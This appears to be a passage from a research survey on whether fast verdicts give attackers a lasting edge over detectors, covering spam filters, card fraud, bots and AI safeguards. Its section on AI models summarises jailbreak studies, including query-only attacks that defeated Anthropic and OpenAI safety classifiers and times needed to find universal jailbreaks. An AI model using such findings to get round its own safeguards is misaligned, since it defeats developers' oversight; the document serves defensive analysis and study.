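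Bad labels do more harm when attackers choose which cases to mislabel, as spammers do when they vote "not spam" on their own mail. Diochnos constructs an example in which corrupting slightly more than ε/2 of the labels pushes the error rate to ε. Suppose one scam mailing makes up 2% of a provider's labelled mail. An attacker who flips just over half of that mailing's labels has corrupted only about 1% of the data, but a filter that follows the majority will let the whole mailing through. Random errors at the same 1% rate would raise the number of examples needed by about 4%. Collecting more mail doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can keep corrupting the same share.

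Some spammers control the messages as well as the labels, because they can send mail to their own accounts and then vote on it. Against such an attacker, a learner that must handle any mix of mail cannot guarantee an error rate below ε once the attacker controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a 1% error rate, that share is just under 1%. The proof uses two rules that differ only on one rare kind of message. The attacker adds enough mislabelled copies of that kind to make the labels "spam" and "not spam" equally common for it, so the learner cannot tell which rule is right, however much data it has.

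### Missing labels

Theorists call the problem "apple tasting" when labels arrive only for cases that the detector lets through. The name refers to a buyer who has to taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, and who learns nothing about the apples thrown away. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example.

Helmbold and colleagues, who first studied the model, found a way to convert a detector designed for full feedback into one that works with one-sided feedback. Suppose that with every label available, the detector would wrongly let through at most M₊ cases of misuse and wrongly block at most M₋ legitimate cases. ("Positive" here means "let through", the reverse of its usual meaning in fraud detection.) After the conversion, the expected number of mistakes over T cases is at most

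M₊ + 2√(T · M₋).

With ten mistakes of each kind and a million cases, 20 mistakes under full feedback become a bound of about 6,300.

Nearly all of the increase comes from wrongly blocked cases. Misuse that gets through produces a label that can be used to correct the detector, but a wrongly blocked case produces none, so these errors are exposed only if the detector releases some cases it classifies as misuse. If it releases each such case with probability p, then in the worst case, where almost everything is misuse, it lets through about pT harmful cases. Each error in its rule blocks about 1/p legitimate cases before a release exposes it. The total, pT + M₋/p, is smallest when p is √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T · M₋). In the example, p is about 0.3%, and the two kinds of mistake contribute about 3,160 each.

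Real payments are far from this worst case. At one fraud per 1,000 payments, a detector that blocked nothing would make 1,000 mistakes in a million, so a guarantee of 6,300 is useless as a forecast. Releasing 0.3% of the 1,799 payments blocked in the earlier example would let through five or six, of which two or three would be fraudulent. This would cost very little, but so few releases would reveal little about the 999 honest customers the detector had blocked.

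The same bound applies to AI developers, who get labels mainly for flagged conversations, but with the two kinds of mistake swapped. To find what the monitor misses, reviewers would read a random share of the conversations it passed. This takes their time and intrudes on users' privacy, but it doesn't let extra misuse through.

#### Easy and hard sets of rules

Some sets of rules avoid the square root in the bound. Raman and colleagues proved that if some rule in the set is always right, the number of mistakes stays below a constant, grows as √T or grows as T, depending on the set. Under full feedback, only the constant and T are possible, so the √T growth results from missing labels.

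If exactly one of an unlimited number of senders is a spammer, a filter can let everyone through until the spam arrives and then block that sender, making only one mistake. If instead exactly one sender is legitimate, a filter with full feedback can also make only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, a filter that blocks everyone never finds the legitimate sender, and one that keeps testing senders lets spam through, so mistakes grow as √T.

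Any finite set of rules belongs to the constant category. If the detector allows a case whenever at least one surviving rule would allow it, it never blocks a legitimate case, and each mistake eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 rules, it therefore makes at most 999 mistakes, however many cases there are. This bound gives no useful guarantee in practice for a neural network, because the number of possible settings on a computer is finite but extremely large.

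Labels can be wrong as well as missing. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) considers sequences of T cases in which even the best rule disagrees with k labels. For sets of rules in the middle category, mistakes grow roughly as k + √T if the detector makes some of its decisions at random, and as √(kT) if it does not. With a million cases and 1,000 such labels, that is about 2,000 mistakes with randomness and 32,000 without, ignoring constants and logarithms. An opponent can predict what a detector without randomness will block, and can place legitimate cases there, where they will never produce a label.

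A detector can also make fewer mistakes if it chooses the order in which it judges cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) proves that mistakes on a pool of n cases then grow in one of four ways, with a new category of at most log n between the constant and √n. Some sets of rules that were impossible to learn also become easy. Suppose that every order above some unknown amount is fraudulent. An opponent who controls the sequence can keep picking amounts between the largest order known to be genuine and the smallest known to be fraudulent, where the detector can only guess. If the shop has the whole pool in front of it, it can start with the smallest order, approve each one until the first fraud, and reject the rest, making only one mistake. But it must wait for each label before judging the next order, which is impractical when labels take weeks. When no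 rule fits all the labels, the constant and log n categories disappear, and regret grows as either roughly √n or n. Choosing the order still helps, because sets of rules like the one in this example stay learnable, with regret of about √n.

### Attackers who alter their appearance

In the models so far, the opponent picks difficult cases but doesn't disguise them in response to a known rule. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) adds this kind of disguise. Its main example is lending, where applicants improve their credit scores to get a loan and the bank sees repayment only from those it accepts. Each applicant knows the bank's rule and has d measured features, such as income and existing debts. Applicants can shift these features by a total distance of up to δ, which changes how they look to the bank but not how likely they are to repay.

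The bank's best response is to raise its threshold to allow for the disguise, and to learn only from applicants whose features are certain to be unaltered. If the applicants are a random sample of a varied population, regret still grows as √T, but the bound also contains a constant of about (1 − δ)^(−d). With ten features and δ = 0.5, the constant is 1,024, and the bound for a million applicants exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing. Harris and colleagues offer an alternative whose regret grows as d · T^(2/3), or about 100,000 in this example. It starts by accepting everyone for a while, since applicants have no reason to disguise themselves when nobody is refused. A bank could perhaps afford this with small loans, but a payment company that announced such a period would attract card thieves.

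If an opponent also chooses who applies, the bound becomes T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where T is the number of applicants and d is the number of features. With ten features and a million applicants, this is about 316,000 extra mistakes, or nearly one for every three decisions. These are upper bounds for particular algorithms, and better algorithms may exist.

### What worst-case bounds leave out

A bound of 6,300 mistakes means that a suitable detector can keep the expected number below 6,300, whatever the opponent does. Real attackers won't necessarily cause that many, because they have limited time and money, often copy one another, and don't know the detector well enough to pick the most damaging case every time.

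A detector can also have low regret and still perform poorly, because regret compares it with the best fixed rule, and every fixed rule may be bad if attackers keep changing their methods. Simple counts of mistakes also treat all mistakes alike, although missing a $400 theft and declining a legitimate coffee purchase do very different amounts of harm.

Defenders cannot find the combined effect of delay, noise and missing labels by multiplying the factors for each. Each formula has its own assumptions, and the noise formula counts the examples needed for training, while the other two count the mistakes a detector makes while learning.

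### Labels older than the attack

Label delay does the most damage when attackers change their methods faster than labels arrive. Suppose attackers switch methods every five days and labels take ten days to arrive. On day 20, the newest labels describe day 10, and the attackers have switched twice since then. The detector is training on methods that attackers have already abandoned, and ten times as many labels would not help. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) makes the general point that learning becomes impossible when conditions change about as fast as feedback arrives.

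In this example, each method lasts five days. Cutting the label delay from ten days to six would not help, because each method would still be gone before its first label arrived. If retraining took no time, a four-day delay would let the detector block each method on its last day, and a two-day delay would let it block the method for its last three days.

The example assumes that each new method has nothing in common with the old ones. But a spammer may reword a message and keep the link to the same website, in which case the old labels still help. Attackers may also return to a method that worked before. *DT-GOL* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from late labels in changing conditions, warns that when a change is new, forcing it into an old pattern slows the detector's adaptation. Methods that correct for the delay statistically also work poorly, because they assume stable conditions.

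A detector doesn't need fresh labels if it has already learned the difference between misuse and legitimate use and that difference is fixed. Vernade and colleagues show that learning is possible even when attacks change, if some early signal has a stable relationship with the eventual outcome. For example, a bank may wait weeks for a fraud complaint but see within an hour that someone has tried the same card at ten other shops. If a constant share of such cards turn out to be stolen, the bank can learn from these bursts without waiting for complaints. Thieves can break this relationship by spacing out their purchases, and the bank would then need new labels to relearn it.

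## How much does an attacker learn from being blocked or let through?

Attackers usually learn within seconds or minutes whether an attempt passed, but not why, whether the next one will pass, or whether this one will achieve their goal. The claim that attackers have a lasting advantage assumes that this feedback is immediate ground truth. How close the feedback comes to that varies by domain and by the attacker's goal.

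### Spam

Spammers can't see into a recipient's inbox. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming tested how much this matters, using POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter he wrote. A Bayesian filter learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and scores new messages accordingly. He padded a short spam message with random words, some of which the filter might associate with legitimate mail. Without feedback, only 0.04% of the padded messages got through (Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*).

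The attack relied on feedback, which he got by adding a web bug to each message, a tiny image stored on the sender's server. When the recipient's mail program fetched the image, he knew someone had opened that version, and he trained a second Bayesian filter on its added words. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. He called the attack impractical. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, agreed that it took too much effort for a single user but thought it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter.

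Web bugs give ambiguous feedback. Wittel and Wu point out that a fetched image doesn't prove that the filter passed the message, because the recipient may have been looking through the junk folder. If nobody fetches the image, the filter may have blocked the message, or the recipient may have deleted it unread. Mail programs can stop this feedback by not loading remote images. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, welcomed a Windows XP update that made Outlook Express block remote images by default from senders outside the user's address book.

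A spammer can instead open an account with the provider and send test messages to it. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much this helps. They trained two filters on Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, the same general type as POPFile, and the other used a method called maximum entropy. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through each filter.

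| Feedback | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| Thousands of test messages | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Tens of thousands of test messages | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The spammer could do fairly well without feedback by choosing words common in public texts, such as news articles, but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam because many spammers were already using them. Public knowledge can therefore replace some feedback, though the best results still required tests.

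How many tests are worth running depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 tests reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million mailboxes. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many.

What a spammer learns about one filter may not apply to another. Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of a short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. The SpamBayes filter rated 943 of them legitimate, while CRM114 caught all 1,000. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test because the messages had little of the header information that filters normally use. He also quotes the programmer Paul Graham as arguing that the most useful words are the names of a person's friends and the terms they use at work. These differ for each recipient, so a test account reveals more about a shared filter than about a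 personal one.

Spammers can also make up for missing feedback by sending more messages. In another experiment, Graham-Cumming attacked a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. He flooded it with one-word spam messages, each containing a different nonsense word, to dilute what it had learned about real spam. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages through, or about 3,400 for each one delivered.

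An attacker earns nothing from a delivered message until someone reads it and responds. The attacker can use a test account to check whether the filter passed the message, but can learn whether the offer works only from real recipients.

### Payment cards

A card thief learns almost at once whether a charge went through, but a refusal may only mean that the card no longer works. In an invented example, a thief tests 1,000 stolen cards, of which 400 are already dead, and the detector blocks 20% of the tests on the other 600. The thief sees 520 refusals, but the detector caused only 120 of them, or 23%. A thief who throws away every refused card loses 120 working ones. The refusals are also a poor guide to what the detector looks for, because most of them come from dead cards.

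An approval also goes out of date, because the bank may block the card before the thief uses it again.

A thief finds out whether a purchase was blocked before finding out whether it made money. Someone who buys goods with a stolen card must wait for them to arrive and usually has to resell them to make any money. The wait is shorter for purchases that can be used immediately, such as digital gift cards.

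### Bots

A website that suspects a visitor is a bot can show a challenge page, such as a puzzle to solve. The bot's owner sees the page almost immediately, before the site has decided whether to allow or block the visit. Sites also challenge real people, so the page is weaker evidence of detection than an outright block. It also doesn't reveal whether the site reacted to the internet address, the browser or the bot's behaviour.

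An attacker gets a clearer result from trying to open an account, but usually has to verify a phone number to do so. The platform may still remove the account weeks after letting it register. By then the attacker has done many things with the account and must guess which of them led to its removal.

An open account is only a means to an end. Someone who sells followers gets paid when a customer buys them, and may have to replace any whose accounts the platform removes. A scammer earns nothing until a victim sends money. In both cases, an account can pass every check at registration and still lose its owner money.

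### AI models

A refusal from an AI model is usually obvious within seconds. If the model answers, the user knows only that the safeguards let the answer through. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) classifies responses to jailbreak attempts as rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. Most people can recognise a refusal or an irrelevant answer but may need expert knowledge to tell an incorrect answer from a successful one.

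Researchers also have trouble telling whether a jailbroken model's answer is correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. For one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead relied on its existing safeguards and reworded school maths problems to be about things like bombs. The model refused 92.8% of these.

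The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when someone jailbreaks it. If b is the share of questions the model gets right before it learns to refuse them, and j is the share of jailbroken answers that are right, then

jailbreak tax = (b − j) / b.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, for example, the tax is 50%. The highest tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured was 92%, which would reduce an accuracy of 90% to about 7%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the models still had the knowledge. Some jailbreaks with very different taxes were about equally good at getting past refusals. A user who sees only that the model has stopped refusing can't tell how much the jailbreak has reduced its accuracy.

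These tests used models from 2024, and maths problems are only a stand-in for harmful requests. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues directly examined answers to harmful requests in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026). Their method splits an answer into steps, uses web searches to check each one, and checks whether the steps are in a sensible order. They applied it to samples of answers that earlier evaluations had counted as successful jailbreaks. On three of four public benchmarks, 22.1% to 51.0% of these answers failed the check.

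The checking method relies on a language model and can make mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 answers that were meant to look harmful but be wrong, which models had given instead of refusing. It rated 42% of them as successful jailbreaks, compared with 57% to 96% for five other automated methods. The researchers did not verify that every answer was wrong, so some of those it accepted may have been correct.

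Another test used 137 harmless how-to guides, with the steps rearranged so that at least one came before something it depended on. Three of the five older methods rejected at most 17% of the rearranged guides whose original versions they had accepted. Procedures matter here because about 95% of the multi-step requests in the benchmarks asked for instructions, and instructions can fail even if every step is correct on its own.

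These judges were automated, and a human expert might do better. But Nikolić and colleagues note that even people need considerable expertise to judge the quality of harmful content. The users who depend most on a model for dangerous technical help are therefore often the least able to check its answers. Testing the instructions could take weeks and expose the user to injury or arrest. For this kind of misuse, a developer's reviewer may recognise the jailbreak long before the user knows whether the answer works.

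Attackers get much faster feedback from other kinds of misuse. Someone who asks for malicious code can often run it to see whether it works, and someone who wants a convincing scam email can judge the draft by reading it. A wrong answer to a harmful request is still a failure of the safeguards, even if it doesn't help the user.

### How much information a verdict carries

A verdict of "allow" or "block" carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a detector uses one of a million equally likely rules and an attacker wants to find out which. At best, each verdict rules out half of the remaining rules, so the attacker needs at least about 20 verdicts (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). For a billion rules the minimum is about 30, so it grows slowly as the number of possible rules increases.

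The attacker achieves this minimum only if every attempt is one that half of the remaining rules would block. If the attacker can already predict the verdict, it carries much less information. When the chance of a block is p, the average information in a verdict is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

An attacker can learn up to one bit from a verdict when the chance of being blocked is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 99%. At 99%, the attacker would need about 250 verdicts on average, even in the best case, to find the right rule among a million. A verdict also reveals less than one bit about the detector when it has several possible causes. For example, a refused card may have been dead already rather than flagged by the detector.

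The counting argument puts a limit on how fast an attacker can identify a rule, but many attackers only need one attempt to pass, and that could be the first. If each padded spam message has a 0.04% chance of delivery, a spammer will get one in 2,500 through on average, without needing to know why. The argument also depends on the attacker being able to list the possible rules and work out what each would do, which is unrealistic for a large neural network.

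### How the number of queries grows

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many queries, or tests that return the detector's verdict, an attacker needs to evade a detector without giving up much. The attacker starts with an ideal attempt that the detector blocks, and every change makes it less useful to the attacker. A spammer's sales pitch gets weaker with each altered word, and a card thief who skips a suspicious purchase loses what it would have brought in. The attacker aims to find an attempt that passes while giving up little more than necessary.

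They proved their main results for linear detectors, which add up a weighted score for each feature and block anything whose total is above a threshold. Naive Bayes filters work this way. If the features are continuous quantities, such as amounts, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired, using a number of queries that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

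If each feature is either present or absent, such as a word in a message, and every change counts equally, an attacker needs only a polynomial number of queries to find a way past the detector that takes at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this without fully understanding the detector. Even finding out whether a particular feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

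Detectors that can take any form can be much harder to evade. Suppose a detector looks at 30 features, each present or absent, and allows only two of the roughly one billion combinations. The attacker knows one of the two, but the other would be much more profitable. Nearly every query is blocked, which reveals almost nothing, so the attacker must get lucky or try a large share of the combinations. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Such a detector would be useless in practice because it would also block almost every legitimate case.

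Lowd and Meek also ran simulated attacks on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use, and one attack took almost 6.5 million. More than half of the successful attacks came within 17% of the smallest change to the message that would have worked. But 16% of the attacks on one filter and 28% on the other could not start, because the permitted changes to the message could not alter the verdict.

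The method was designed to be easy to analyse, so an attacker who knows more about email would need fewer queries. Even so, the price of each query matters. Test emails are almost free, but if each query cost $0.08, the price of a phone verification for Meta, 9,000 queries would cost $720 and 261,000 would cost about $21,000.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to detectors for which either the blocked cases or the allowed cases form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear detectors are a special case.

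The best results apply when the blocked region is convex and the attacker's total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. With D features, the number of queries needed is then at most of order

L + √L · D.

L depends on how precisely the attacker wants to find the minimum cost. For example, L is 10 if the attacker initially knows the cost to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to know it to within 1%. With 1,000 features, the attacker would then need about 3,200 queries, ignoring constants. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, one per feature, so no method could do much better.

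If the allowed region is convex instead, their method needs about D⁵ queries for D features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features, that is 10¹⁵ queries, more than any attacker could send, even though the growth is polynomial. This is an upper bound for one method, and a better method may exist.

The way changes to individual features are combined into a total distance can make even more difference. Suppose that the blocked region is convex but the attacker measures straight-line distance from the ideal attempt. To guarantee finding an unblocked attempt within twice the minimum distance, the attacker needs at least (4/3)^((D − 2)/2) queries in the worst case, where D is the number of features. This is about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and 2.3 trillion with 200.

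Both papers assume that the detector stays the same during the attack and that the attacker gets a correct verdict on every query. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real verdicts may be noisy or hidden and that attackers may not know all the features. A spammer must also turn each query into an actual email, which may be difficult. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what an attacker learns would still be useful after the defender retrains the filter.

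### Attacks on AI safeguards

These theorems don't cover the neural networks that guard AI models, so the evidence about those networks comes from tests. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an attacker who saw only whether each query was allowed or blocked could defeat leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attacks took about 660,000 queries for Anthropic and 800,000 for OpenAI, on accounts exempt from bans.

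The Institute's researchers also measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method for getting accurate harmful information across many requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding one for the first model took about 10 minutes, using a publicly known attack, while the second took more than seven hours. By then, Davies's team had broken the safeguards of every model it had tested.

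The time also depended on the subject and the company. For one model, it was about five hours for requests in a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes, and others' took around five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to the companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, and says more capable models are only slightly more robust.

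Davies calls these times a rough measure. They come from specialists who had been attacking models for two years, so a less experienced attacker would probably need longer. The figures are a year old, and both safeguards and attacks have changed since. But a chatbot normally responds within seconds or minutes, whether its safeguards are weak or strong, so the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours probably comes mostly from how many attempts the testers needed and how long they took to think of them, rather than from how quickly they got each verdict.

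## Does faster feedback give attackers a lasting advantage?

The claim that attackers hold a lasting advantage rests on three premises: attackers learn the result of an attempt before defenders do, whoever learns sooner adapts sooner, and whoever adapts sooner wins in the long run. Attackers usually learn verdicts first in all four domains, although they may wait much longer for outcomes. The other two premises need separate evidence. For example, a spammer may know within a minute that a filter has blocked a message but still have no affordable way around the filter.

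### The case for the claim

The best argument for a lasting advantage is that attackers can easily test whether they have succeeded and defenders cannot. Montenegro, an analyst at the technology research firm Futurum Group, makes this argument in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026). An attacker can run an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and see at once whether it works. A defender who has never had a breach cannot tell whether the system is safe or they have just been lucky. AI models improve fastest at tasks that a computer can grade thousands of times, so Montenegro thinks more capable models will widen the gap about as often as they narrow it.

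In *The verification asymmetry*, Saghir (2026) puts the same point in terms of logic. An attacker needs only one example to show that a way in exists, but no number of examples can show a defender that every way in is closed. Saghir applies this to training a defensive AI agent. If the agent examines an alert and wrongly reports that there is no attack, nobody may know until the stolen data appear for sale months later, so the training process cannot reliably score the agent.

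Attackers can also manage with less reliable tools. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, notes that they often need a tool to work only once, while a defender's tool must keep working as conditions change.

Cheap attempts strengthen the argument. If each attempt independently has a chance p of passing, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar result for attackers who use a model to search for prompts that get past a detector. Their probability of success can approach 1 with enough attempts, as long as some chance of passing remains. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks,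 We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if nearly all the attempts fail.

### Problems with the comparison

These arguments compare an easy question for attackers with a much harder one for defenders. A spammer can check whether one message reached one mailbox, but not whether the same method will still work next week across ten million mailboxes. A mail provider can see whether a new rule has stopped a particular mailing, but can't prove that it will stop all future spam. The gap is smaller when both sides face the same kind of question. Montenegro concedes part of this, since an attacker can't conclude from a failed exploit that the target is safe.

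Academic standards may exaggerate attackers' advantage. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), an attack can count as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt to it, so a reader who counts broken defences in the literature could easily overestimate how often attackers succeed in practice.

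Attackers' tests can also take a lot of work. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) studied AI agents that search software for flaws. In an average run, an agent proposed 32 possible flaws and started to check 24 of them. The agents abandoned 63% of the checks they started, completing about nine per run. Running a finished exploit may take seconds, but these agents spent most of their effort finding out whether suspected flaws were real.

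*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked one another's computers while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the computer's services running, the success rates of attack and defence did not differ significantly. However, both sides worked on the same machines at the same time, so the contests removed the delays that slow defenders in real organisations. Those delays are central to the claim about faster feedback.

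### Does learning sooner mean adapting sooner?

Defenders can know about a problem and still be slow to fix it. Montenegro describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners used an AI model to look for flaws in widely used software. Within about a month, the partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. Of 530 flaws the project had passed on for repair, developers had patched only 75. Earlier or better labels would not have helped much, because the developers already knew about the flaws. Attackers face a similar limit, since a card thief who learns that a shop has blocked an internet address still has to get another one.

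Defenders can also adapt before they have trustworthy labels. Stein and colleagues claim that Facebook has two advantages, feedback from users and a view of the whole network, and both help it do this.

User feedback includes deleting posts and rejecting friend requests as well as filing reports. Facebook counts all of these as evidence, even when the user has not accused anyone of misuse. Stein and colleagues found user feedback especially useful against malicious software that sends messages from a victim's own computer, where the sender's internet address looks normal because it is the victim's. To find these compromised accounts, Facebook instead checks whether a classifier flags many of their messages as suspicious and whether many of the owner's friends mark the messages as spam.

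Facebook can see patterns across its whole network that no single user or attacker can see. A person who receives a link from a friend has little reason to be suspicious, but Facebook can see that thousands of unrelated accounts posted the same link within an hour. It also knows what normal activity looks like, so it can notice unusual activity before anyone has labelled it.

Both advantages grow with the size of the attack. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 reports a scam message. A spammer who tests the message on 50 mailboxes will probably get no reports, but sending it to 100,000 people will produce about 100. The spammer learns faster during testing, but has to give the provider information to make money.

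*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. He lists among the defenders' advantages that they can monitor their own networks and share what they find, so an attack on one organisation can quickly lead to a detection rule for many others. But monitoring helps only if defenders use it well. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his team put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it.

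Attackers adapt more slowly when detectors rely on signals that are hard to change, such as internet addresses or established accounts. Stein and colleagues note that hijacked accounts are worth more to attackers than fake ones because they have real friends and a history, so attackers use them more carefully. Attackers can still adapt eventually. Facebook's early phishing detectors relied heavily on internet addresses and the distance between successive logins, and attackers responded by logging in through other people's computers.

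### The price of each attempt

An attacker is nearly certain to succeed with enough attempts, but that result doesn't account for what the attempts cost. If each attempt costs c and passes with probability p, an attacker pays c/p per success on average. If p is 0.1%, a success costs $80 at 8 cents per attempt and $5,000 at $5 per attempt. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker gains from a success.

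Failed attempts may also expose the attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an account has about a 9% chance of success before a ban, so the attacker needs about 11 accounts on average. Lohn makes the same point about network intrusions, where more attempts give defenders more chances to discover the attacker and trace the equipment behind the attack.

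The UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreak took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier, on accounts exempt from bans. If each query carried a one in 1,000 chance of a ban, the same attack would use up about 660 ordinary accounts. An attacker might be able to afford that many if accounts were cheap, but getting them would be much harder if each one required a separate verified identity.

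AI may make attacks cheaper again. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, argues that better models will reduce the cost of a successful attack, either because they need fewer tries or because more of the tries work. It adds that defenders must still review every alert and investigate every incident. Estimates of what attackers can afford may therefore go out of date quickly.

### A profit model

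A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose an attacker earns $1,000 an hour while undetected, nothing while blocked, and pays $3,000 for each change of method. If each method works for u hours and the attacker is then blocked for b hours, the average profit per hour is

(1,000u − 3,000) / (u + b).

The blocked hours include the time the attacker takes to notice the block and prepare a new method, so faster feedback reduces b. The table shows how the result changes with these numbers and the cost of a new method.

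| Hours undetected | Hours blocked | Cost of a new method | Average profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | $3,000 | $417 |
| 8 | 24 | $3,000 | $156 |
| 2 | 4 | $3,000 | −$167 |
| 2 | 0 | $3,000 | −$500 |
| 2 | 4 | $50 | $325 |
| 8 | 4 | $9,000 | −$83 |

Keeping the attacker blocked for 24 hours instead of four hours cuts the profit by more than half. In this model, no amount of blocked time can turn a profit into a loss, but shortening the undetected period can, because a method that costs $3,000 must work for at least three hours to pay for itself.

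The fourth row is a problem for the premise that faster adaptation wins. An attacker who replaces each method immediately but gets only two hours from it loses $500 an hour, while one who takes four hours to respond loses $167. Speed increases the profit from a profitable method and the loss from an unprofitable one. A sensible attacker would stop, or look for a cheaper way to change methods. If a new method costs only $50, because rewording a message is enough, two hours undetected more than covers the cost.

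Blocked time matters more if the attacker has running costs. If staff and servers cost $200 an hour, the attacker in the second row would lose about $44 an hour instead of earning $156. An attacker who could earn more from another target might also give up, even if the current attack was still profitable.

The model also assumes constant hourly earnings. If they doubled every hour, as they might in a fast-growing phishing campaign, catching the attacker after seven hours instead of eight would cut total earnings by about half.

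#### Deterrence

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when an attacker would choose not to try at all. In their model, the defender first decides how much to spend on security. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, it brings in money until the defender repairs it. The attacker stays away when

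m · μ ≥ v · r / c.

The defender finds flaws at rate m and makes repairs after a successful attack at rate μ. The attacker earns v per hour from a working flaw, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds one, and c is what that unit costs. If m · μ is a quarter of what deterrence requires, an attacker who chooses the best level of effort succeeds half the time.

Faster verdicts would raise r by helping the attacker search more efficiently. If r doubled, the defender could restore the balance by finding flaws twice as fast or repairing them in half the time. Late labels reduce μ, because a defender cannot repair a flaw before noticing the attack. If repair took 30 days on average instead of one, the defender would have to find flaws 30 times as fast to deter the same attacker.

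Majumdar and Chavan also show that deterrence can cost more than it saves. A defender may then do best to accept some successful attacks, just as a shop might accept a little fraud rather than pay for more investigators. Continued attacks are therefore weak evidence that the attackers are winning.

### How many systems face such attackers?

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies have little reason to fear attacks that exploit the weaknesses of a machine-learning model. Attackers often have an easier option. For example, malware authors can disguise a program with off-the-shelf tools instead of studying how an antivirus model works. A specially printed patch on a hat could defeat some face recognition systems, but any human guard would notice it.

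Raff and colleagues support this with a calculation about robust models, which are harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary cases. Suppose a normal model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its cases are attacks. They assume, in the robust model's favour, that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that deliberate deception never works on the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, a drop of less than one percentage point. They note that successful attacks can cost far more than ordinary mistakes. If an attack costs ten times as much, the robust model is worth using even if its accuracy is up to about 8.7 points lower.

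The argument that most companies face little risk has one main exception, which is an attacker who can submit attempts and see the results. Attackers can normally do this in all four domains here, so the argument doesn't apply to large mail providers, payment companies or AI developers.

Raff and colleagues also consider it unrealistic that an attacker would corrupt the training data of a typical company. Yet spammers have repeatedly done something similar by casting false "not spam" votes. Mail providers are unusual because they let millions of strangers supply labels.

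### How the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict, the extra effort tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

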